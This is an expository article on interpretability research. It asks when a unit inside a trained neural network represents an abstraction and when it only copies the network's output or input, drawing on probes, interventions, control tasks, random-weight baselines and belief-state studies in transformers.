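# When a unit inside a trained network represents an abstraction and when it only copies the trained output

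## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture, into an answer by computing many intermediate numbers. Programmers do not choose what these numbers stand for. Training determines that, and researchers in the field called interpretability try to work it out afterwards. They often find a part of the network that is active whenever a certain answer is right. That part may represent the property the answer is about, or it may only copy the answer that training rewarded. These are hard to tell apart because the property and the rewarded answer nearly always occur together.

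### A network trained on mislabelled squares

Suppose engineers train a network to sort pictures into squares and circles, using 500 pictures of each shape. Human annotators label the pictures correctly, except that they label 40 dark circles "square". After training, the network reproduces every label, including the 40 false ones. A researcher then finds two units in the network, where a unit is any part whose activity one can measure and change. Unit A is active only for the 500 squares. Unit B is active for all 540 pictures labeled "square".

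| Pictures | Number | Label | Network's answer | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 500 | square | square | active | active |
| Circles with the right label | 460 | circle | circle | inactive | inactive |
| Dark circles with the wrong label | 40 | square | square | inactive | active |

The units agree on 960 of the 1,000 pictures, or 96%, and differ only on the 40 errors. A researcher who checked 20 pictures at random would have about a 44% chance of seeing none of the 40, and the units would then look identical. An error rate of 4% is low for real data. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) cites estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong. Unit A is realistic too, since Du, Mondorf and colleagues, in *Reason to Rote* (2025), and Liu and Lu, in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization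 Coexistence* (2026), trained networks on partly false answers and could still recover the true ones from inside the networks.

The 40 errors show that unit A does not follow the annotators' label, but unit B could follow either the label or the answer that the network is about to give. The label and the answer are the same on all 1,000 of these pictures, so telling the two possibilities apart requires new pictures on which the network's answer differs from the label the annotators would give. Suppose the researcher finds a new dark circle that the annotators would again call "square", while the network answers "circle". Unit B would be active for this picture if it follows the label and inactive if it follows the answer. One such picture proves little, but a few dozen would settle the question.

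If the annotators mislabelled every dark circle in the set, Unit B might instead respond to anything square or dark, which is a property of the picture, not of the labels or answers. Again, the training data cannot show whether it does.

### Neurons, layers and directions

The neuron is the smallest part of a network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through an activation function (Freiesleben, 2023, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*). One common activation function replaces every negative sum with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired answer and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error.

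The desired answer, or training target, is the answer that training rewards for a given input. In the squares case it is the annotator's label, and in a language model it is usually the next word of a text. The output is the answer the trained network gives. The two can differ on any input, and they match on the 1,000 pictures only because the network fitted its training data completely.

"Output" can also mean either the network's scores or its answer. The network in the example computes a score for "square" and a score for "circle", and its answer is the label with the higher score. Scores of 0.99 and 0.01 lead to the same answer as scores of 0.51 and 0.49. A unit may therefore carry a good deal of information that is missing from the answer but already present in the scores.

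A layer with d neurons produces d numbers for each input. We can treat these numbers as a point in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in that space is also a list of d numbers. To measure how strongly the direction is present, we compute a projection by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For example, if a layer of three neurons has activity (2, 1, 0) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. A single neuron is the special case in which the direction has one entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere.

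Researchers disagree about whether neurons or directions are better to study. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues write that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and that this has moved attention towards directions. Many groups now train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, whose entries are called learned features. But Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), found that the neurons in one type of layer are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. The word "unit" covers neurons, directions and learned features, so the squares case does not depend on who is right.

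### Input, internal state and output

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer a compact notation. A network is a function f from inputs X to outputs Y. Cutting it at some inner layer gives an internal state Z:

X → Z → Y

A function f₁ computes the internal state Z from the input X, and a function f₂ computes the output Y from Z, so that f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)). The network receives information about the world W only through some process of observation, such as a camera. For a network that reads handwritten digits, X is the 784 brightness values of a small grey picture, Y is ten scores, and W is the people who drew the digits. In the squares case, X is the pixels, Z is the activity of the layer that contains units A and B, and Y is the pair of scores. A unit is a simple function of Z. For a neuron, this function picks out one of the numbers in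 Z, and for a direction, it projects Z onto that direction.

The training target is not part of the chain. The annotators' labels shaped f₁ and f₂ during training, but the finished network receives no label with a new picture. Unit B can match the label the annotators would give that picture only through something in X, such as the darkness that misled them.

### Probes and interventions

Most of the evidence about units comes from two methods. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property from a network's activity while the network stays fixed. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply each activity by a learned weight, add a constant, and turn the result into a prediction. A probe for true shape would be right on all 1,000 pictures if given only unit A, and on 960 if given only unit B. The table shows that even 96% accuracy is not strong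 evidence that unit B represents shape.

Barez and colleagues give further reasons to interpret probe accuracy with care. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activity, but later layers may not use it, because a layer may hold information left over from earlier processing. A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If the difference is small, it is unclear whether the probe has found anything in the network.

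That check would not catch every shortcut. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), probes had to predict the colour of one particular node in a diagram. They reached 100% accuracy on image patches that contained coloured nodes, without identifying which node a patch showed. They read the local colour, which correlated with the right answer in the training data. The researchers countered this by adding diagrams without the node in question, for which the correct response was "not applicable". In the squares case, new pictures likewise break a correlation in the original data.

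An intervention changes a unit's activity while the network runs, to see what else changes. Li and colleagues describe an example from 2017, when Alec Radford and others trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether a review was favourable. Human readers judged the network's continuations negative when the neuron was fixed at 0 and positive when it was fixed at 1. This is much better evidence of a causal role than a probe can give, though a later paper questioned how much the neuron matters for prediction.

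An experimenter can strengthen or remove a direction by adding a multiple of it to the whole layer's activity or subtracting one. Adding three times the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the activity (2, 1, 0) gives (3.8, 3.4, 0) and raises the projection from 2 to 5. Subtracting twice the direction from the original activity gives (0.8, −0.6, 0). The projection is then 0, so the direction is gone, but the rest of the activity remains. If removal doesn't change the output, the network may still have used the direction, since other parts can hold the same information. If an addition changes the output, the change may have come through a route the network does not normally use.

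If the researcher switches off unit B and the network begins to answer "circle" for squares, then unit B has a causal role in the answer. The result doesn't show whether unit B represents the label, the answer the network is about to give, or "square or dark", because a unit representing any of these could drive the output.

### What the unit carries, and whether it is a concept

The squares case raises two questions. The first is whether a unit carries the property itself, the label that training rewarded, or the output. Li and colleagues point out that finding sentiment represented inside a network whose task is to report sentiment is uninteresting, since the task all but forces it. The same is true of unit B in a network trained to answer "square". Unit A is more surprising, because training pushed the output the other way on the 40 dark circles. A more formal test is to check whether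 everything the unit carries can be computed by some simple function of the output or of the raw input.

The other question is whether a system with such a unit has a concept of a square. The answer depends partly on what "concept" means. Barez and colleagues use the word for any distinct, reusable piece of information that is identifiable across different instances or contexts. Unit A could meet that standard if it kept responding to squares in drawings, photographs and so on. Freiesleben separates two roles that concepts play. The abstractional role is to apply to some things and not to others, so that whoever has the concept can sort things reasonably well. Concepts also have a functional role, which is to let whoever has them do things. A child who has learned addition can solve moderately hard sums they haven't seen before but may still fail when one of the numbers is negative, so having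 a concept comes in degrees.

Unit A sorts the shapes well, but we can learn little about its functional role from this example because the network can only answer "square" or "circle". A person who knows what a square is can draw one, count its corners, or work out what shapes result from cutting it along a diagonal. We could know exactly what unit A carries and still not know whether it could support abilities like these.

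### Why the answer matters

The question matters in practice because people want to rely on units in cases unlike the training data. Suppose unit B does respond to anything square or dark, and a new collection consists of 500 squares and 500 dark circles. Unit B would be active for every picture, and its agreement with true shape would fall from 96% to 50%. If unit A follows shape, it would still be right every time. Freiesleben mentions a real failure of this type, in which a network learned to distinguish huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Such failures matter more now that probes are used outside the laboratory. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes, once a tool for diagnosis, have become safety monitors that check a model's activity for signs of deception or high-stakes requests.

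Another reason is that a unit is worth reading only if it adds information to the output, which anyone can see without opening the network. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the model always answered YES, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on an inner layer separated valid from invalid conclusions with a ranking score of 0.96. (This is the chance that a random valid case ranks above a random invalid one; guessing gives 0.5.) But much of this information was already in the output, since the gap between the model's own scores for YES and NO had a ranking score of 0.887. The gap was always on the YES side of the threshold, and moving the threshold raised accuracy to 81%. In a larger model of the same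 family, the probe's advantage over the gap shrank to less than 0.01.

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) reports the same pattern in five models that review computer code. The test used 147 pairs, each made up of a function with a known security flaw and its repaired version. A probe ranked the flawed version as riskier in 61–67% of pairs, while the models' written verdicts were identical for both versions in 72–97% of cases. The probe's lead was smaller against the scores behind those verdicts, and when the models reasoned step by step before answering, that lead was statistically significant for only one of the five.

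The scores also don't help on some inputs. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Measures based on the output distinguished right answers from wrong ones at only 0.44–0.64, while probes reached 0.80–0.94. On most ordinary question sets the difference nearly vanished. The paper attributes the gap on TruthfulQA to models giving wrong answers with confidence, so that their scores reflect confidence rather than truth. The 40 dark circles are a small version of this. They are the only pictures in the training set on which unit A adds anything to the network's answer.

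## Representations that can be read off the output or the input

The notation X → Z → Y comes from Li and colleagues' proposed definition of "world models", a phrase researchers had used in conflicting senses. The definition also works for a single unit. It has two conditions that exclude trivial cases, in which a unit only repeats something already present in the network's output or raw input.

### A model inside a network

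Li and colleagues represent observation as a function α that takes the world W and produces the input. For product reviews, W includes the writers and their feelings, and α is the process of writing and collecting the reviews. A model M is a simplified picture of the world, such as a single number for how much a writer liked the product.

Two functions lead to M. The modelling function φ₁ starts from the world, and for reviews it is the judgement of a human labeller. The function g starts from the internal state Z, and a probe is the usual example. The network contains the model if both routes give the same result for every state w of the world:

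φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

On the right, someone writes a review (α), the network processes the text (f₁), and g reads a number from the network's activity. On the left, a person judges the sentiment. The two sides need to match only approximately, since few networks compute anything exactly.

If g could be any function, almost every layer would satisfy the definition. If a layer kept enough information to reconstruct the text, g could reconstruct it and run a powerful sentiment classifier on the result. The equation would then hold even if the network itself had not computed sentiment. The definition therefore requires g to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear functions or projections onto one neuron. It also restricts φ₁, because otherwise a researcher could apply any g to the network's activity and call the result a model of the world. Usually φ₁ must be a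 function that a person can understand, a requirement that Li and colleagues admit is vague.

A representation g(z) is emergent if no simple function h of the output satisfies h(f₂(z)) = g(z), and learned if no simple function h of the raw input satisfies h(x) = g(f₁(x)). "Simple" must mean the same kind of function throughout, so if g is linear, h must be linear too. A unit that fails the first condition is a copy of the output, and one that fails the second is a copy of the input. "Emergent" here does not mean that something appeared suddenly during training, and a unit can fail to be "learned" even though training produced it.

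In the squares case, unit B is a copy of the output if it follows the network's answer, since h only has to map "square" to active and "circle" to inactive. No function of the answer can reproduce unit A, because the network also answers "square" for the 40 dark circles.

### The sentiment neuron

The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes a network trained to classify sentiment. It had sentiment neurons, which the task almost requires, and "intensification" neurons, which are active for words that strengthen a sentiment. A sentiment neuron that matches the final label is a copy of the output. An intensification neuron can be useful for the task but probably isn't a copy of the output, because words like "very" strengthen both praise and complaints, and the label doesn't show whether the review contained such a word.

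Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found their sentiment neuron in a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews only to predict the next byte (roughly a character). With a single threshold on the neuron's final value, they classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Sentiment can't be read off the next character. After the letters "th", for example, the next one is probably "e" whether or not the writer liked the product, so the sentiment neuron is emergent by this standard.

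When Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron at −1 or 1 (Li and colleagues give the values as 0 or 1), the negative reviews sometimes still contained favourable sentences. Radford and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data held over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The experiment bears on whether the neuron drives the output, for which Li and colleagues have a separate causal condition.

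Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, doubted that the sentiment neuron was as important as it looked. Their sentiment classifiers, trained on the network's activity, reached 92.28% accuracy on IMDB with all the units, 91.77% without the sentiment neuron and 91.46% with that neuron alone. On three collections of shorter reviews, using the neuron alone lowered accuracy by about three percentage points, while deleting it changed accuracy by less than one point. They also drew 1,000 random groups of 100 units, and most of these groups gave higher accuracy than the sentiment neuron.

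Comparing 100 units with one is lopsided, but it shows that much of the sentiment information is spread through the network. The neuron is nearly sufficient for reading sentiment in long reviews, but it isn't necessary. This doesn't conflict with the intervention, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from their classifiers' input and left the text-writing network unchanged. It also doesn't affect whether the neuron is emergent, which depends on the output and not on what other units carry.

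In another test, they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review in one of the short collections. The accuracy of a classifier that used the network's final state fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. A classifier that used the average state over the whole review was unaffected. The test involved all the units, so it is weak evidence about the sentiment neuron in particular, but Radford and colleagues had described that neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment. M may then be better described as "the sentiment of the last few words" than as "the sentiment of the writer", which is what Li and colleagues put in their table for this example.

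### Whether the output is an answer or a list of probabilities

A unit can count as representing an abstraction or as only copying the output, depending on whether "output" means the network's answer or the scores behind it. Li and colleagues use both meanings in their two worked examples. The output Y is a list of confidences in the handwritten-digit example and a single next character in the sentiment-neuron example.

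*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) shows experimentally that a linear function of the next-word probabilities of a small set of words can solve a standard sentiment task. A simple example of such a function is the probability of a favourable word minus the probability of an unfavourable one, which gives the first word a weight of 1, the second −1 and every other word 0. If a model gives "great" a probability of 0.06 and "awful" a probability of 0.01, the difference is 0.05, so the prediction is "favourable". A sentiment unit in a network that predicts words may therefore be a copy of the output, if "output" means the whole list of next-word probabilities.

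This result doesn't carry over directly to the 2017 network, which predicted bytes. There are only 256 possible bytes, and a "t" could begin "terrible" or "the". The 256 probabilities probably reflect some sentiment, particularly just before an adjective, but very little in the middle of a word.

For the last layer of a large language model, the broader reading has a drastic consequence. Such a model computes one score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) by multiplying its last internal state z by a matrix U, so that y = Uz. Suppose z has 4,000 entries and there are 50,000 tokens. There are then many more scores than entries, and as long as the columns of U are linearly independent, a linear function recovers the entire state from the scores:

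z = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀy

Every direction in that layer is then a linear function of y, so no linear representation there can be emergent. Representations in earlier layers can still qualify as emergent, because the steps between those layers and the scores are not linear. The narrow reading, which treats only the single most likely token as the output, is too lenient. Almost anything qualifies under it, including a unit that counts the words in the review so far.

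The same thing happens with the squares. Suppose the network's score for "square" is 0.99 on every real square and 0.70 on every dark circle with a false label. Unit A is then active exactly when the score exceeds 0.9. It is emergent relative to the answer, but relative to the scores it is a copy of the output, provided that a threshold counts as simple. The logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues was a real case of this, because the answer was always YES but the scores were informative. Some representations pass even the broader test. For example, a belief state is the set of probabilities an ideal predictor gives to the hidden states of the process that produces its data, and it can hold more information than the full list of next-token probabilities.

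### Structure that is already in the input

It is less certain that the sentiment neuron is a learned representation. On the same IMDB reviews, Radford and colleagues compare it with an older method that applies a linear classifier to counts of single words, pairs and triples. That method reached 91.87% accuracy, only 0.43 points below the neuron. Similar accuracy doesn't make the neuron a copy of those counts, because the condition requires h to match the neuron on each review. The neuron misclassified 7.70% of the reviews and the older method 8.13%. The two would disagree on 0.43% of reviews if the older method also misclassified every review the neuron did, and on 15.83% if they had no errors in common. We can't tell from the published accuracies where the actual disagreement falls in that range.

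It also matters what we treat as the input. A linear function of the raw bytes, with one weight for each position in the text, would be nearly useless for predicting sentiment. Counting words is simple, but it isn't a linear function of the bytes. So the neuron may well count as learned when compared with linear functions of the bytes, but as close to a copy when compared with linear functions of word counts.

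For every word in a large body of text, one can count how often each other word appears nearby. This gives each word a long list of numbers, which a standard technique can compress to a few hundred. In the compressed lists, one direction may correspond to gender and another to the relation between a country and its capital. Li and colleagues point out that people had noticed such structure long before the neural networks that became famous for it. A network that receives these lists as input already has a rough linear model of social and geographical facts, so finding the same model in an inner layer shows little about what the network has done. They also warn that the uncompressed lists are so long that some linear function will map them to almost any model of moderate size, which makes even the class of linear functions too broad.

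Their other example comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Let the state of a system be a point in n dimensions that moves according to a fixed smooth rule, and let an observer record only one number at each time step. Takens's theorem states that, under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 successive recordings contains a smooth, reversible image of the full state. A pendulum has two state variables, its position and its velocity. A film that records only the position would seem to lose the velocity, but the theorem guarantees that five successive frames are generally enough to recover both. For small swings the recovery is even linear. If the pendulum's angular frequency is ω, the frames are one unit of time apart and ω is not a multiple of π, then

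v(t) = ω · [x(t+1) − x(t−1)] / (2 sin ω)

Velocity is the difference between two input positions multiplied by a constant, so a linear probe can read it directly from the input. Finding velocity in the inner layers of a network trained to predict the next position therefore doesn't show that the network discovered a hidden variable. In more complicated systems, the recordings may be a highly nonlinear function of the state. A linear probe would then fail on the input but succeed on an inner layer, and the representation would count as learned because the network had made the state linearly readable.

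### Control tasks

Researchers usually can't list every simple function of the input, so they use indirect tests. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed the idea of testing a probe on random labels. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activity of ELMo, a network that produces a list of numbers for each word in a sentence. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags. If "dog" drew the adverb tag, it had that tag in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and its accuracy on the random ones its selectivity.

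A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one extra layer of neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe could have achieved much of its accuracy on the real tags by memorising words.

Hewitt and Liang also used linear probes to compare the two layers of ELMo with an untrained layer that received the same word vectors.

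| Layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| First trained layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Second trained layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe predicts the real tags hardly better from the second trained layer than from an untrained one. But results with the random tags show that individual words are much harder to recognise from the trained layer's activity. A probe on this layer therefore probably depends less on word identity, which is copied from the input, and more on something the network has computed from context.

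The method assumes that random labels can't be present in the network's activity, so that success on them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its own probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection has some force, because a network that clearly represents word identity makes any table of words and tags easy to learn. Low selectivity may therefore reflect the network as much as the probe.

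Researchers now adapt control tasks to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on the real labels, shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes tested in the main layers had higher ranking scores than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

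### Untrained networks as a baseline

One test is to train a probe on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any property the probe can read from it was already easy to read from the input. Li and colleagues recommend a version of this test when X and Z differ so much in size that their linear functions are hard to compare.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper applies the test to BERT, a widely used language network. The researchers trained sentiment probes on each of its layers and on 100 copies with random weights. If k of the B random copies do at least as well as the trained network, the probability of such a result by chance is

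p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With five such copies out of 100, p is 6/101, or about 0.06. Every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish any of them from the random networks. Random weights scramble a word like "terrible" the same way each time, so a probe can still recognise it. The trained network's lead over the random ones did grow in the later layers, and 1,000 sentences is a modest sample, so BERT may add something this test was too weak to detect.

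The paper also tested Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that linear probes could read the location of places from a language model. In a small model, the trained vectors that stand for each token before any further processing already accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and by the end the difference was far too consistent to be chance. Most of the location information was therefore already in the token vectors. Training produced those vectors, so the information was learned in the ordinary sense, but the layers above them added little to it.

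The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies with random weights. They scored each learned feature by having a language model describe what activates it, then having a model judge whether marked words in new passages fit the description. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers removed each token's identity by giving it a new random vector every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

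Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks that these scores don't capture. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens by its entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of activity that falls on token i. A feature active for only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active for eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks it tended to stay low, which suggests that many of their features only mark the presence of a particular word. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, since a feature that responds equally to eight unrelated words also has an entropy of 3. The researchers cite a study of chess-playing networks in which autoencoders found considerably more structure after training than before it, and they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing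 in trained networks.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the autoencoder. They fixed parts of it at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at changing the network's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The result raises a separate problem from copying the input, because the network may contain a representation that no simple function of the input yields, while the autoencoder's direction for it depends largely on the autoencoder's random starting values.

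### Copies of the output and abstractions

An abstraction is a representation of one property that stays the same when other properties vary. A unit can represent an abstraction, copy the output, do both, or do neither. In the table below, the property is squareness, and the shape's darkness varies.

| | Follows squareness at every shade | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy of the answer** | A unit for "square" in a network that learned from 1,000 correct labels | Unit B, if it follows the network's answer |
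| **Not a copy of the answer** | Unit A | A unit that follows the brightness of one corner pixel |

Suppose the engineers correct the 40 false labels and train the network again, and the new network has a unit that behaves exactly like unit A on every picture. This unit is a copy of the output, because the network answers "square" whenever the unit is active. But it follows squareness just as well as unit A did, since only the network's answers have changed. We can therefore tell whether a unit is a copy by comparing it with the output, but to tell whether it is an abstraction we have to compare its activity across pictures that differ in other ways.

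A sentiment unit in a sentiment classifier may therefore be an abstraction, even though Li and colleagues are right that finding it there is unsurprising. A unit can also be emergent without being an abstraction, as with the corner-pixel unit, which is a copy of the input.

The 2017 sentiment neuron is emergent relative to the next character, but that alone doesn't make it an abstraction. The network learned from Amazon reviews, and the neuron still sorted film reviews from another website, which supports calling it an abstraction. However, in short reviews, one added word easily swayed the network's final state. If the neuron is equally easy to sway, it follows the tone of the latest words more closely than the writer's opinion.

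## Representations that hold more than the output does

A belief state can hold more information than the next-symbol probabilities, because two histories can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for the symbols after it. A unit that distinguishes such histories carries information that no function of the output can recover. Researchers have looked for such units in networks trained on artificial sequences, where they can calculate an ideal predictor's belief state, and in networks trained on board games.

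### The Zero-One-Random process

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The process has three hidden states, S₀, S₁ and S_R, in which it is about to emit the 0, the 1 and the random bit, respectively. An ideal predictor knows these rules but not where in the cycle the sequence began. Its belief state is the list of probabilities it gives to S₀, S₁ and S_R, which is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) before any symbol arrives.

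To update on a symbol, the predictor multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the state emits that symbol. It then moves each result one step along the cycle and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the first symbol is 1. S₀ can't emit it, S₁ always does (weight 1/3), and S_R does half the time (weight 1/6). These weights move to S_R and S₀ respectively, so the new belief is (1/3, 0, 2/3). If a 0 follows, S₀ contributes 1/3 and S_R contributes 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so the belief after "10" is (1/2, 1/2, 0). For the history "01", the belief after the 0 is (1/3, 2/3, 0). The 1 then rules out S₀, so the process was in S₁ and must now be in S_R.

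| History | Belief in S₀, S₁, S_R | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the next two are 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last column is half the probability of S_R, because a 1 always follows a 0 emitted from S₀. A unit that tracks the probability of S_R would have the values 1/3, 0 and 1 in the three rows. The next-symbol probabilities are the same in all three rows, so a copy of the output would have the same value in each. The unit that tracks S_R is therefore emergent in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense, even on the broad reading of "output".

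The difference affects predictions one symbol later. If a 0 comes after "10", the process must be in S₁ and the following symbol will be 1, whereas if a 0 comes after "01", the process is in S₀ and the following symbol will be 0. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries forward only a fixed set of numbers, so it must represent the two histories differently to make these predictions. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can use the earlier symbols at every step to recompute its place in the cycle. The theory therefore gives a weaker reason to expect belief states in transformers, and experiments are needed to determine whether they are there.

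### Belief states in a trained transformer

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers with four layers to predict the next symbol of two other processes. At each position in the sequence, every layer of a transformer adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which here had 64 entries. The researchers ran every possible input of up to ten symbols through the trained network and recorded the residual stream a. They calculated the exact belief b for each input and used ordinary linear regression to find the matrix W and constants c that best satisfied

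b ≈ Wa + c

The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the symbols A, B and C. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. The regression recovered this fractal from the last layer, where it emerged gradually during training. The fractal remained clear when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point in the middle of the triangle.

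These controls are good evidence that the belief is in the network, but Mess3 is a poor test of whether it goes beyond the output. Each hidden state favours one symbol, and adding up the transition probabilities that Shai and colleagues list gives, for the state that favours A,

P(next symbol is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × P(this state)

The same equation holds for B and C. Subtracting 0.114 from each next-symbol probability and dividing the result by 0.659 gives the whole belief state. The fractal is therefore a copy of the output if "output" means the list of probabilities.

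The second process, Random-Random-XOR, avoids this weakness. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. No two symbols are correlated, so a predictor has to combine at least three. The process has five hidden states and 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities. The regression failed on each layer separately, including the last, and succeeded only when the researchers joined the residual streams of all the layers into one vector.

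They then measured the distance between each pair of belief states as the network represented them. The distance between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in these distances (R² = 0.95), and the distance between the next-symbol probabilities accounted for only 31%. For Mess3, both distances matched the network's closely, as expected from the equation above.

The shuffling and the 20% test covered only Mess3. They would have been useful for Random-Random-XOR too, because joining four layers gives the regression at least 256 numbers to work with, and the process can produce only some of the 2,046 binary sequences of one to ten symbols. However, for both processes the regression error fell as the network got better at predicting, which suggests that training produced the structure.

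Failure on the last layer fits the theory, because that layer only has to supply the next-symbol probabilities and can drop information that matters only later. Failure on each layer taken alone is harder to reconcile with the idea of a unit, because a direction in the joined list runs through several layers at once. Li and colleagues point out that intervening on such a representation may require changing several layers together. The task also did not require the network to store beliefs in a form that a linear regression could read. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs.

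### Later searches for belief states

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, examined how a transformer arrives at the Mess3 pattern. Partway through the network they found a different fractal that did not match the belief states. Only the final layer's pattern matched them. An experimenter who expected exact beliefs at every stage would have missed or misread the intermediate pattern.

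A bigger worry is that the beliefs may already be easy to read from the input. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on a process with four hidden states. The process had three versions, whose symbols gave clear, moderate or weak evidence about the state. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with R² values of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777, respectively. But probes on an untrained transformer of the same design, and probes given only the last four symbols, did about as well, so these beliefs were not "learned" in Li and colleagues' sense. The objection is weaker for Random-Random-XOR, because whether two bits differ is not a linear function of the bits. A network with random weights could still make some of that information linearly readable, so an untrained baseline would be useful there too.

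Evidence from realistic text is more limited. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a network on text shaped by a hidden variable with eight states. The best single layer gave an R² of 0.49. The probe rated the true state most likely for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for belief states among learned features. A group of features can form the corners of a triangle merely because each covers a different range of one variable, without any of them representing a mixture of possibilities. Only one group passed both a test of prediction and an intervention, and the paper calls its findings preliminary.

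### Whether networks use their belief states

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the beliefs they found. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) changed the same Mess3 network's activity along the directions picked out by an ordinary regression probe. This hardly affected the output, even though the probe read the beliefs almost perfectly.

The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. For directions that are uncorrelated with one another, the weight on each is

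w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Here the covariance is between the belief and the activity along the direction, the variance is that of the activity, n is the number of cases, and λ sets the penalty on large weights and is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose one direction has variance 4 and covariance 0.8, and another has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.2 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along a direction in which the network's activity barely changes. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become about 0.195 and 0.01. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight.

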